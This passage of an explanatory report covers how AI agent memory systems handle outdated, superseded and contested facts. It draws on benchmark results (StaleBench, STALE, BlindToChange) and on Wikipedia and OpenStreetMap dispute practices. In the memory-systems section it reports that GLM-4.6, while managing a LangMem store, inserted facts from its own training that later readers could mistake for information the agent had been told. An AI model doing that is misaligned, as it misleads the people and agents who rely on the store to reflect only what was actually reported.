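**Marking the old version as invalid** uses the same check but keeps the old statement, labelled as invalid, and the search ranks valid statements first. With matching by name, it scored the same as overwriting and took up about twice the space. With matching by similarity, it did slightly worse than overwriting, because a correct statement wrongly marked as invalid ranked below the one that had replaced it. But the correct statement was still in the store, so someone could restore it.

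### The same first result with very different answers

To test how the search results affected answers, Murshed gave the top five results of each policy to two language models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, and asked them the same questions. Without any results, Qwen2.5 answered 8.8% correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 24.4%, so they knew few of the answers from training.

Re-sorting by date doubled the share of questions for which the current version ranked first, but it lowered Qwen's share of correct answers from 55.8% with plain similarity search to 32.9%. GLM-4.6 improved slightly, from 61.1% to 67.7%.

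To find out why, Murshed compared two policies that returned the same first result for all 468 questions. Both looked up the name in the question and put the newest statement about that subject first. One policy kept all the older versions, which filled some of the remaining four places. The other overwrote them, so those places held statements about other subjects. Current@1 was 98.9% for both, but contamination@5 was 99.8% for the policy that kept older versions and zero for the one that overwrote them.

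| Correct answers | Qwen, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen, with dates | GLM-4.6, with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older versions kept | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Older versions overwritten | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The first result was always the same, so the older versions ranked below it must have caused the difference. Current@1 could not show this difference, and current@5 was even higher for the policy that led to worse answers, because a store that keeps everything is slightly more likely to return the current version somewhere in the top five.

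Murshed also built prompts by hand to test the effect directly. With only the current statement, Qwen was right 99.1% of the time. When Murshed added a single old statement, its accuracy fell to 85.0% if the current statement came last and to 31.4% if it came first. Qwen mostly gave whichever value came last. Search software usually lists the best result first, so a successful re-sort put the current value where Qwen was least likely to choose it. Reversing the list raised Qwen's accuracy after re-sorting from 32.9% to 70.3%. GLM-4.6 was less sensitive to the order, with 63.7% and 59.2%, but adding the old statement still lowered its accuracy by more than 35 points.

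Showing the year next to each statement almost closed the gap for both models. If a builder has reliable dates, adding them to the prompt is therefore the obvious first fix, since it takes almost no effort and the software doesn't have to work out which statements concern the same fact.

Dates don't always solve the problem, however. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them higher numbers meant newer statements. With one current statement and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one of the unrelated statements with the outdated version of the fact cut their scores to 44.6% and 87.8%, and every new error was the outdated value. The newer statements were deliberately untrue; one named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The outdated value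 often matched what the models had learned in training, which probably made it harder to reject.

Splitting the task into two steps can help. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) had GPT-4o mini first list every retrieved statement that matched the question, without choosing between them. A program then picked the statement with the highest number. On the longest history they tested, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Letting the model choose from the list worked just as well there, so the improvement came mainly from making the list. However, on 45 questions about updates in long chat histories, the two-step method got 26 right and the ordinary method got 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

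None of these readers is among the strongest models of late 2026, and a stronger one might make better use of dates and numbers. But if two undated notices give different weight limits for Mill Bridge, nothing in the text shows which is newer, so even a very capable model can only guess, rely on what it learned in training, or report the conflict.

### Recognising that two statements concern the same fact

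Before software can overwrite an old statement or mark it as invalid, it must identify which old statement the new one replaces. Without identification numbers like OpenStreetMap's, it can compare only the wording, and three authors may call the same bridge "Mill Bridge", "the bridge" and "the Mill Lane crossing".

Murshed tested this by using the full name only in the first statement about each fact. Later statements used a short form where a usable one existed, such as "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard" and "Los Angeles" for "Los Angeles Rams". The questions still used the full name. The table shows how often the current version came first under each matching method.

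| How the software matched statements before overwriting | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact full name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Spelling similar to a listed name | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Spelling, for questions as well | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| List of names and short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| List with short forms, for questions as well | 99.4% | 91.2% |
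| GLM-4.6 decides | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Perfect matching of statements | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Exact matching was almost perfect with full names but nearly useless without them. The spelling method compares groups of three letters. "Ebrard" contains four (ebr, bra, rar and ard), which are among the 12 in "Marcelo Ebrard", counting the space as a letter, so the two names share 4 of 12.

Even perfect matching fell to 82.7%, because the search can miss the right statement even when it is stored. A question about Marcelo Ebrard may not be similar enough to a sentence that only mentions "Ebrard". Matching the names in the question as well as in the statements solves much of this problem and requires no extra data.

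A name list can only match the names it contains. When Murshed expanded the list from the 468 names in the questions to 2,995, the spelling method had more chances to pick the wrong name, and it fell 29 points short of perfect matching, up from 11. The spelling method also can't connect the nickname "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, but a table of known nicknames can. In a test with real nicknames, using such a table for both statements and questions put the current version first 98.5% of the time.

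Leaving the decision to a language model didn't solve the problem. Murshed gave GLM-4.6 the four most similar stored statements and asked which, if any, concerned the same fact. With short names, the right statement was among the four 86.1% of the time, but the model often failed to match it and left more than half of the facts split across several entries. The model had no list of names, and Murshed tried only one prompt.

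Yadav proposes a stricter rule for replacing statements. Software breaks each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Mill Bridge, weight limit, 7.5 tonnes). If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different object, it replaces the stored one. If all three match, it is a duplicate, and if no stored statement has the same subject and relation, it is a new fact. The rule does not use the statements' wording or the similarity of their embeddings.

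Yadav tested the rule on 90 changes to software, such as a timeout rising from 1800 to 3600 seconds. A model using the rule gave the current value in 95–100% of cases, depending on the type of change, compared with 20–43% with plain retrieval. Much of the difference arose because the model often declined to answer when plain retrieval gave it both values. When Yadav required an answer, the model gave the outdated value in 15–40% of cases with plain retrieval and 0–3% with the rule.

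The difficult part is breaking up the statements correctly. Yadav's test sentences differed only in the value that changed, and the software recognised about 97% of the changes. It recognised only about 44% in a set of messier sentences, which Yadav set aside because some were malformed. "Vans over 3.5 tonnes must now use the bypass instead of the bridge" gives a weight limit for Mill Bridge without using the words "Mill Bridge" or "weight limit". The rule also needs an explicit new value, so it can't handle news that makes an old fact false without replacing it. The next section covers this problem.

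A rule that replaces a stored value whenever a new one differs can delete facts that are still true. A footballer can play for a club and a national team at the same time, and a bridge can have two access restrictions. In a larger test by Murshed, most of the 2,904 facts could have several correct values at once. Overwriting with perfect matching returned 89.0% of the valid values in the top five results, compared with 94.0% for recency weighting, which deletes nothing. The builder therefore has to decide which relations can have more than one value.

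### How four memory systems performed

Many builders use a ready-made memory system advertised as handling updates. Murshed tested three of these, Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem, and also ERASE, a published method that Murshed had to rebuild because it had no packaged version. The test used 150 of the facts, with 329 statements. Qwen2.5 14B always answered the questions, while either Qwen or GLM-4.6 managed the memory. For comparison, the table also includes plain search, and overwriting with names matched by spelling in both statements and questions.

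| System | Current version first | Correct answers | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46.0% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 83.3% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem with Qwen | 77.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
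| ERASE with Qwen | 86.0% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 95.3% | 98.0% | 81.3% |
| Overwriting by name | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |

Mem0's documentation describes a step in which a language model compares each new memory with similar old ones and decides whether to add, update or delete. The older release, 0.1.118, did this and made 149 updates and 31 deletions. But with Qwen managing the memory, an update often changed a memory's label and left the outdated text in place. The current version came first 91.3% of the time when judged by the labels, but only 57.3% when judged by the text. Release 2.0.11 no longer made the comparison when adding memories the normal way, and the 329 statements produced 857 memories and no updates.

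Graphiti marks old facts as invalid but keeps them. The marking worked reasonably well, happening 157 times for 179 changes, but the default search didn't use the marks and returned invalid facts alongside valid ones. When Murshed put the valid facts first, the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3% with no change to the stored data.

LangMem rewrites stored memories when related information arrives. With Qwen, this worked fairly well as long as the statements used full names. GLM-4.6 combined the statements into career histories, such as "Honda (2000–2003), Yamaha (2004–2010), Ducati (2011–2012)". Because these histories contained both old and current values, the current version alone rarely came first. About a quarter of the top memories also mentioned years after 2020, although no statement in the test did. GLM-4.6 had evidently added information from its own training to the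 store, where a later reader could mistake it for something the agent had been told.

ERASE retrieves the five stored facts closest to each new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6, it did best of the four methods. With Qwen, it also deleted facts that the new statement didn't mention, and for 13.3% of the questions the results contained no version of the fact. Short names limited ERASE with either model, because a statement about "Ebrard" may not retrieve the older fact about "Marcelo Ebrard" that it should replace.

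A builder can check for several of these faults in a few minutes by storing "Mill Bridge has a weight limit of 7.5 tonnes" and then "Mill Bridge has a weight limit of 3.5 tonnes", asking for the limit, and reading the text of everything the search returns. The check is worth repeating with a short name and after every software update. A similar check with two sentences about Peter Sagan revealed the change between the two Mem0 releases.

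### When dates or arrival order are wrong

Re-sorting relies on the dates attached to statements, while simple overwriting relies on the order in which they arrive. Murshed scrambled the dates and the arrival order separately to test what happens when a computer's clock is wrong, an import resets the dates, or reports arrive late. The table shows how often the current version came first.

| Policy | Both correct | Dates scrambled | Arrival order scrambled |
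|---|---|---|---|
| Re-sort by date | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% |
| Weight by recency | 78.4% | 45.1% | 78.4% |
| Overwrite with latest arrival | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Overwrite only if the date is newer | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% |

A policy did about as badly as plain similarity search when the information it needed was wrong, and all the policies did that badly when both kinds of information were wrong. Marking statements as invalid gave no protection if the software marked them in order of arrival.

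Late reports are a more common problem than complete disorder. Suppose a driver notes on Monday that Mill Bridge is open, but the phone has no signal. The council closes the bridge on Tuesday, and the phone uploads the note on Wednesday. A store that overwrites with the latest arrival will replace the closure with the driver's older note. Murshed tested this by making the newest statement for some facts arrive before the one it should have replaced. The score for overwriting fell from 97.2% to 87.5% when this affected 10% of the facts, to 72.9% at 25%, and to 48.6% at 50%. Contamination@5 stayed at zero throughout because the store had only one version left, and the reader had no sign that anything was wrong.

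An agent can avoid this by overwriting a stored statement only when the new one has a later date, provided the date refers to when someone observed the fact. A builder should therefore store the observation date separately from the arrival date and use the observation date to decide which version is newer. If a statement has no observation date, it is safer to keep both versions and flag the conflict.

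A correct date can also mislead a reader if it refers to the wrong event. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, each with the time of its last edit and a supposed download date, which doesn't indicate how current the text is. One download date matched the date in the question and the other was a day later. When the researchers moved the matching date from the newer version to the older one, the accuracy of five open models fell by 38 to 51 points, and the models mostly gave the older answer instead. Telling them to ignore the download dates barely helped.

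GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are much stronger models, lost at most 2.3 points in the same test, too little to distinguish from chance. They may therefore handle a mixture of dates far better than the models in StaleBench. But no reader can correct a date that is wrong, whether by accident or because someone forged it. The section on planted documents covers forged dates.

### When to overwrite and when to keep the history

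Overwriting suits a store that the agent can rebuild from its source, such as a local copy of bus times. It keeps the store small and keeps old versions out of the prompt even when they have no dates. It is a poor choice wherever a matching error would destroy the only record, as happened to the 26 facts lost in StaleBench.

Keeping the history takes storage, but it lets an agent or auditor answer questions about the past. Database designers distinguish between when a fact was true and when the database recorded it. Suppose the council lowered the weight limit on Mill Bridge on 1 March and the notice reached the store on 5 March. If a five-tonne van crossed on 3 March, an auditor needs both dates to see that the limit had already changed but the agent could not have known. Yadav's system keeps this kind of record. When a new value arrives, the system gives the old entry an end date and a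 link to its replacement, and leaves that entry out of ordinary searches.

To answer a question about the present, an agent should retrieve only the currently valid entry. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, compared two ways of storing changes in an agent's memory. Readers answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when the memory described the history in prose, and 72 of 81 when it presented old and new versions as separate dated entries. Spencer attributes the difference to the reader seeing outdated values. If the question is about the past, the agent can retrieve the entry that was valid on the day in question.

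History also matters when a change may not be a real update. *MemTxn* (2026) notes that a rule that picks the newest version "does not establish semantic truth". If two mappers are in an edit war over whether vans may use Mill Bridge, the newest version shows only who edited last. *MoM* (2026) points out that overwriting reduces such a conflict to one answer, and that a system like Graphiti settles it by date and cannot leave it open. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes a shared memory that marks one version as current and keeps the other, labelled as superseded or contested. With that label, an agent that finds a second value for Mill Bridge can tell whether it is an old limit or part of an unresolved disagreement.

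## Noticing that new information has made an old fact false

Overwriting and re-sorting both need a later entry that gives a new value for the old fact, and often no such entry exists. Suppose the delivery agent's memory contains the plan "Parcels for the north bank go over Mill Bridge". The council then posts a notice that it is closing River Road, the only road from the depot to the bridge, for six months of rebuilding. The stored plan no longer works, although the bridge stays open and its map entry is still right. The notice doesn't mention the bridge, and a search for the route to the north bank may not return the notice.

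### The STALE benchmark

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call it an implicit conflict when a new statement rules out an old belief, given general knowledge of the world, but nobody has said the belief is out of date. Their benchmark, which is unrelated to StaleBench, contains 400 such scenarios from conversations between a user and an assistant. In half of them, both statements concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the new statement concerns a different fact that makes the old belief false, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The River Road notice is an example of this second kind.

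Language models wrote the scenarios, and researchers reviewed and edited them. Each history has 50 conversations and about 150,000 tokens, and only two of the conversations matter. The benchmark asks three separate questions per scenario, or 1,200 in total. For the broken leg, they are roughly:

- **Recognising the change:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **Resisting an outdated premise:** Since the user enjoys cycling to work, what scenic route could they take tomorrow?
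- **Acting on the change:** I have to be at the office tomorrow morning. How should I get there?

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage correct for changes to the same fact, then for knock-on changes. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the project's code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

| System | Recognise | Resist | Act | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
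| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

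Four other models and four other memory systems all scored below 15%. The models without a memory system had both statements in their prompt, so a failed search can't explain their errors.

Models that recognised a change did not always act on it. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of the changes to the same fact but acted correctly on only 39%, so in at least 37% of those scenarios it answered the direct question correctly but failed the practical one. Some of this gap comes from errors by the automatic judge. When people graded 80 of the practical answers, they accepted 42, including 7 that the judge had rejected. On the direct questions, the judge rejected no answers that people accepted. Adjusting for this would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's practical score from 71% to about 85%, which removes most of its gap, but Qwen's only from 39% to about 47%. The two abilities also seem partly independent, since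 Claude Opus 4.6 acted correctly on more knock-on changes than it recognised.

Performance dropped even more when the question assumed the old fact was still true, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 92% to 30%. A dispatcher could unintentionally cause the same error by asking "Since Mill Bridge is the quickest way, when should the van leave?" when it no longer is.

Knock-on changes were harder for nearly every system, although recognising some of these changes requires a bold inference. In one example, a user who was used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot. The system is expected to conclude that the user has moved, but a careful person might ask whether the user is on holiday. Every STALE scenario also includes a change, so a system that treated every old memory as unreliable would do well on the first two tests.

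### When the update is retrieved but ignored

Chao and colleagues examined where LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested, failed. For the practical requests, the new statement was among the top 20 search results 67.8% of the time, but LightMem still answered wrongly in 78.6% of those cases. For questions with an outdated premise, the new statement was among the top 20 results 77.5% of the time, and LightMem answered wrongly in 99.0% of those cases.

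One user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem answered correctly when asked whether the user still lived in Seattle. But when asked for Seattle neighbourhood resources, it ranked the old Seattle memory first and the best Austin memory tenth, and gave advice about Seattle. The request's false premise therefore misleads the system when it answers, and also steers the similarity search towards the memory that matches it.

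LightMem could have caught many of these conflicts earlier. It compared each new statement with three stored memories, and the old statement was among them in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

Agents can also ignore a contradiction they have just observed. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studied 100 such cases in a simulated household. The agents formed a wrong belief after taking an action, and the next observation barely changed it. The researchers picked cases in which the agent had ignored the observation, so the study shows how this happens but not how often.

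### Settling the state when a statement arrives

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, deals with the conflict before anybody asks a question. With the broken leg, it works like this:

1. A language model extracts what the new conversation implies about the user's present state and files it under one of ten areas of life, in this case health.
2. The model predicts which other areas the change could affect, such as transport, and the system collects the old memories filed there, plus a few from elsewhere.
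3. The model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. The cycling memory becomes stale. Nobody has said how the user travels now, so the current way of commuting is unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the system answers from the active memories and rejects any premise that depends on a stale one.

The "unknown" label would suit River Road, because the notice rules out the stored route without naming another.

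CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better recognition and resistance to outdated premises. With CUPMem, the model still acted correctly on only 32% of changes to the same fact and 43% of knock-on changes, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. The ten areas are fixed and describe a person's life, so a delivery agent would need its own list, with areas such as roads, vehicles and depots.

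Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a similar premise check on 100 small cases, with the links between memories supplied by hand. The full system made 3 errors on 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact. It made 50 without the premise check and the correction that the check adds to the prompt.

### Checking the draft against what has changed

CUPMem's main weakness is acting on a change. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, try to fix this after the model has drafted its answer. Fact-checking software usually lists the claims in a draft and looks each one up, which can miss outdated assumptions that the draft doesn't state. For example, the delivery agent might draft "The van should leave at 8:00 to arrive by 8:20." The 20-minute estimate depends on both River Road and Mill Bridge, but the draft mentions neither. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts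 claim by claim, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and all answers to questions with a false premise, but in only 38% of answers to practical requests.

Their system, StateAuditor, adds a check in the opposite direction, starting with each changed fact and testing whether the draft fits its current value. Sun and He define a draft d as depending on a fact if changing the fact would change the substance of d, whether or not d mentions it. Let Dep(d) be all the facts d depends on, Say(d) the ones it states, and C the facts that have changed. Checking claims can find only the problems in Say(d) ∩ C, while the new check is meant to cover the larger set Dep(d) ∩ C. In practice, a language model has to estimate what the draft depends on, and C contains only the changes that the search has found.

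In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 drafted answers from short excerpts of the full STALE histories. An earlier version of StateAuditor already checked in both directions. The newer version also has GPT-5.5 propose a specific change, such as Seattle to Austin, with a quotation for the old value and one for the new. Ordinary code confirms that each quotation matches a single stored entry and that the entry with the new value is later. GPT-5.5 then rewrites the draft if it depends on the old value.

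| Percentage correct | Recognise | Resist | Act | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 45.3 | 17.0 | 56.3 | 39.5 |
| Earlier audit | 73.5 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Audit with dated changes | 71.5 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 73.6 |

The result of 73.6% against 68.6% therefore compares two versions of the audit. The earlier version had already produced most of the improvement over unchecked drafts. The gain of 5.0 points has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.2, and nearly all of it comes from resisting false premises and acting on changes. To check that extra computation wasn't the cause, Sun and He ran a control with the same evidence, rewriting model and number of calls, but without the proposed changes, and it scored 69.2%.

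The code that checks quotations and dates did not improve accuracy in a test on 100 scenarios. It can't detect whether the later statement makes the earlier one false, and it approved all 290 test pairs in which the later statement did not. Its benefit is that an auditor can see which two entries led to a rewrite.

More than a quarter of the answers were still wrong. The search found both the old and the new statement only 58% of the time, and the audit can't use a notice that the search misses. The audit didn't improve results on a harder set of 120 scenarios. The full version also interfered with good answers, rewriting 80% of drafts in conflict-free examples, mostly to add a question for the user. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% and scored 72.3% on STALE. Dispatchers would probably stop reading the agent's questions if it asked one about four routes in five, so the repair-only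 version looks like the better choice for deliveries.

### Newer models and outside sources

The STALE results table includes no models released after early 2026. Claude Sonnet 5's result of 39.5% without an audit suggests that a newer model alone doesn't solve the problem, at least when it is given only excerpts.

*MEME* (2026), a benchmark that covers software projects as well as personal life, found even lower scores for memory systems. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) describes *MEME*'s two hardest tasks. In the first, a system must apply a stated rule to work out a new value after something else changes. In the second, it must detect that the old value is no longer reliable and that nothing has replaced it, as with River Road. Six memory systems averaged about 3% on the first task and about 1% on the second. Most stronger models didn't close the gap. *MEME* names one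 exception, an agent that kept its memory in files and used Claude Opus 4.7.

Newer models show signs of progress in maintaining their notes. In an example from Letta's *Evaluating memory in production agents*, Claude Fable 5 learned a general rule from a series of corrections, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth dated correction below the others. Letta sells agent memory software, and its test measures how tidy the notes are rather than whether the agent acts correctly.

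*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing shared knowledge. One agent leaves a team, four others change the shared state, and the first agent returns with its old memories. TRACE looks for events during the absence that might undermine each memory, then has a model verify each suspected link. On STALE's knock-on changes, Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8% with TRACE, compared with 70.3% with the best simpler method, and Qwen3.5-122B scored 52.3%, compared with 30.0%. On a subset of 60 scenarios, CUPMem scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9% but used four times as many tokens. TRACE's score on that subset fell from 73.3% for the shortest absences to 43.3% for the longest. Only the setting was shared, because the facts still came from STALE's personal conversations.

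The best evidence on outside sources concerns web search. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after their training data ended. One case was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died that March. The researchers asked directly whether he was alive, and separately asked which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword. They kept a request only if the model, with search turned off, recommended the person all three times it was tried.

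With the companies' own search tools and high reasoning effort, the models scored a median of 27.5 points lower on the indirect requests than on the direct questions for deaths, and 15.0 points lower for departures from office. At low effort, the difference for deaths was 40.5 points. In a common set-up that recorded every search, most failures on deaths happened because the model never ran a search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search at all for 23% of these requests, even at high effort. GPT-5.4 at high effort searched for nearly all of them and avoided the dead person 94.5% of the time.

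The gap therefore extends beyond personal memory, but its cause can differ. In STALE, the models had the update but failed to use it, whereas in BlindToChange they mostly failed to look for one. Telling an agent to verify its assumptions would help with the second problem, but not always. Phukan and colleagues describe a safari reserve that is open but has few animals because of a drought. Likewise, an agent that checks whether Mill Bridge is open will correctly find that it is, and still send the van towards a closed road.

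None of these studies tested knock-on changes in a map or a folder of public notices. Routing software already solves part of the problem for maps. Once somebody marks River Road as closed, the software stops using it, so it no longer offers any route from the depot over the bridge. That doesn't help if the closure appears only in a text notice, or if the agent reuses a saved route. CUPMem's approach is also harder to apply to a shared source, because the agent may have no right to edit the entries and no list of who relies on them, though it can keep its own marks beside them. A later section covers the separate task of finding conclusions that an agent has already drawn from a withdrawn entry.

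### Tests a builder can run

The builder can write about 30 pairs, each with a stored fact and a later event that undermines the fact without mentioning it. The agent should answer three questions about each pair, in separate sessions. For example, it could be asked whether vans from the depot can still reach Mill Bridge, when a van should leave "since Mill Bridge is the quickest way", and how to deliver tomorrow's parcels to the north bank. The builder should grade the last answer by the route the van would take, because an agent can mention the closure and then ignore it. Even if all 30 routes are right, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%.

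The set also needs events that look relevant but change nothing, such as the closure of a footpath beside River Road. An agent that reroutes vans because of that closure is overcorrecting, and STALE would not detect this error.

When the agent fails, the builder can paste the notice into the prompt and ask again. If the answer is now right, the search missed the notice or the agent never looked for it. If the answer is still wrong, the agent has the information and isn't using it, so better search won't help. Some tests are worth repeating with a month of unrelated notices after the closure, since TRACE did worse after long absences.

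For saved routes, ordinary software can do much of the state-to-draft check. It stores each route's list of roads and compares that list with every new closure before the van leaves. A language model only has to extract the road name and dates from each closure notice, and a person can check these against the original text.

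## Recognising that an entry is contested

When a new value replaces an old one, the old value normally does not return. In an edit war, such as the one over the access=no tag on Mill Bridge, editors keep restoring it. Each version looks like an ordinary update, so the agent can notice the dispute only by looking at the earlier versions.

### Counting reverts that go both ways

Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its articles. *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that uses this history to find disputes automatically. The program doesn't need to understand the text, so it works in any language.

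The program numbers the versions of an article. If a later version j has the same text as version i − 1, the editor of version j has reverted the editor of version i. Suppose version 1 of the Mill Bridge entry has no access tag. Ann adds access=no in version 2, and Ben removes it in version 3. Version 3 matches version 1, so Ben has reverted Ann. If Ann restores the tag in version 4, that version matches version 2, so Ann has also reverted Ben. Sumi and colleagues call it a mutual revert when two editors have each reverted the other.

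One-way reverts are poor evidence of a dispute because many just remove vandalism. The peaceful Wikipedia article on Benjamin Franklin had 1,789 reverts, more than the 1,293 in the bitterly disputed article "Israel and the apartheid analogy". When researchers kept only mutual reverts, in which two editors revert each other, the results changed greatly for Franklin and very little for the disputed article.

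Some vandals do come back to restore their edits, so the researchers also gave more weight to conflicts between established editors. Their measure of controversy is

M = E × Σ min(N_a, N_b).

The sum covers pairs of editors a and b who have reverted each other. N_a and N_b are the numbers of edits each has made to the article, and E is the number of editors with at least one mutual revert. The sum leaves out the topmost pair, so a feud between only two people scores zero.

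Suppose Mill Bridge had its own Wikipedia article with these mutual reverts, counting each pair once:

| Pair | Edits by each | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 120 and 80 | 80 (left out) |
| Ann and Carl | 120 and 40 | 40 |
| Ben and Dora | 80 and 30 | 30 |

The sum is 40 + 30 = 70, and four editors took part, so M is 4 × 70 = 280. If Ann reverts a vandal once, M doesn't change. If the vandal then restores the damage once and leaves, the new pair adds only 2 to the sum, but E rises to 5. M therefore rises to 5 × 72 = 360.

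To test M, the researchers judged the 30 highest-scoring articles in each of five language editions by hand and found that 143 of the 150 were controversial. A plain count of mutual reverts did almost as well, with 138, while counting all reverts gave 128 and counting edits gave 92. M was less reliable further down the list. In a random sample of 30 English articles with scores around 1,000, only 18 were controversial.

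For a map entry or a page in a company wiki, the plain count is a better choice than M. M scores the dispute between Ann and Ben over Mill Bridge as zero because it involves only two people, and an entry with a dozen versions could never score close to 1,000.

### Wars that settle, recur or never end

Sumi and colleagues estimated that about 24,000 of the 3 million articles in the English Wikipedia of November 2009 were controversial, which is less than 1%. In *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues set the threshold at an M of 1,000 and found about 12,000 articles above it in data from January 2010, with fewer than 100 scoring over a million. These figures cover all articles, but an agent's questions may well concentrate on the topics people argue about, so it could encounter controversial articles more often.

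The researchers also tracked M from edit to edit. In many of the controversial articles, it rose slowly, then quickly, and levelled off as the editors reached a consensus. In many others, no consensus formed because new editors kept arriving to continue the fight. Almost every article with a score above a million followed this pattern. A small share alternated between edit wars and calm. In 44 articles about solid facts, the wars were about 1,300 edits apart on average, possibly because newcomers were unhappy with what earlier editors had agreed.

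The controversy score M almost never falls, so a high value may come from an edit war that ended years ago. The date of the latest mutual revert is a better guide to whether a dispute is still going on.

The end of an edit war doesn't show that the better argument won. Yasseri and colleagues found that debates on Wikipedia's discussion pages rarely ended on their merits. More often, somebody intervened from outside, one group clearly outnumbered the other, or the participants were exhausted. The length of a discussion page is an unreliable sign of conflict. It rises with the controversy measure M in the English Wikipedia (a correlation of 0.54), but Hungarian editors generally revert each other without discussion.

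### OpenStreetMap's "on the ground" rule

OpenStreetMap had its first edit war in November 2007, when mappers disagreed about whether places in Northern Cyprus should have Greek or Turkish names. Under the default rule on the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputes* page, when discussion can't resolve a dispute, mappers should record the names people use at the location, which in Northern Cyprus are the Turkish ones. Names in other languages go in separate tags, such as name:en for English.

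The rule works best when there is a sign to look at. The Data Working Group, which handles disputes and serious vandalism for the OpenStreetMap Foundation, applied it to street names in Crimea in 2012, two years before Russia annexed the peninsula. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Data working group/Disputes*, mappers could change a main name only if they had visited the place or seen a photograph of the sign, and a law about the official language wasn't enough. The group also told mappers to ask for help if a supposed vandal had a real point of contention and came back to "revert the revert", which is close to the test for a mutual revert.

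Editors couldn't agree on whether Jerusalem's main name should be in Hebrew or Arabic, so the group removed it until they could agree and added a note explaining why. An agent that treats every blank field as missing information would misread this one and might try to fill it in.

Borders are harder because often nothing on the ground settles where they run. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Information for officials and diplomats of countries and entities with disputed territories* (2013) states that the map records the borders that are "most widely internationally recognised" and best match realities on the ground, generally meaning physical control. These two criteria can assign the same land to different countries. Control can also change daily during a war, and the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories* page explains that mappers typically stop updating the border then.

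Sometimes there is no usable evidence. In 2025, OpenStreetMap mappers fought an edit war over whether Lake Gistova is in Greece, in Albania or in both. Apparently nobody has surveyed the border there, and there is no map or official data that OpenStreetMap can legally use. The map therefore still shows the lake as it did before the edit war, although nobody has established that this is correct.

### The 2018 decision on Crimea

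After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the OpenStreetMap Foundation's Data Working Group kept the peninsula in the boundary relations of both Ukraine and Russia and marked it as disputed. In *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2014-06-05 Special Crimea* (2014), the group admitted that this was not a good long-term solution and that having a region in two countries might cause problems for people using the data.

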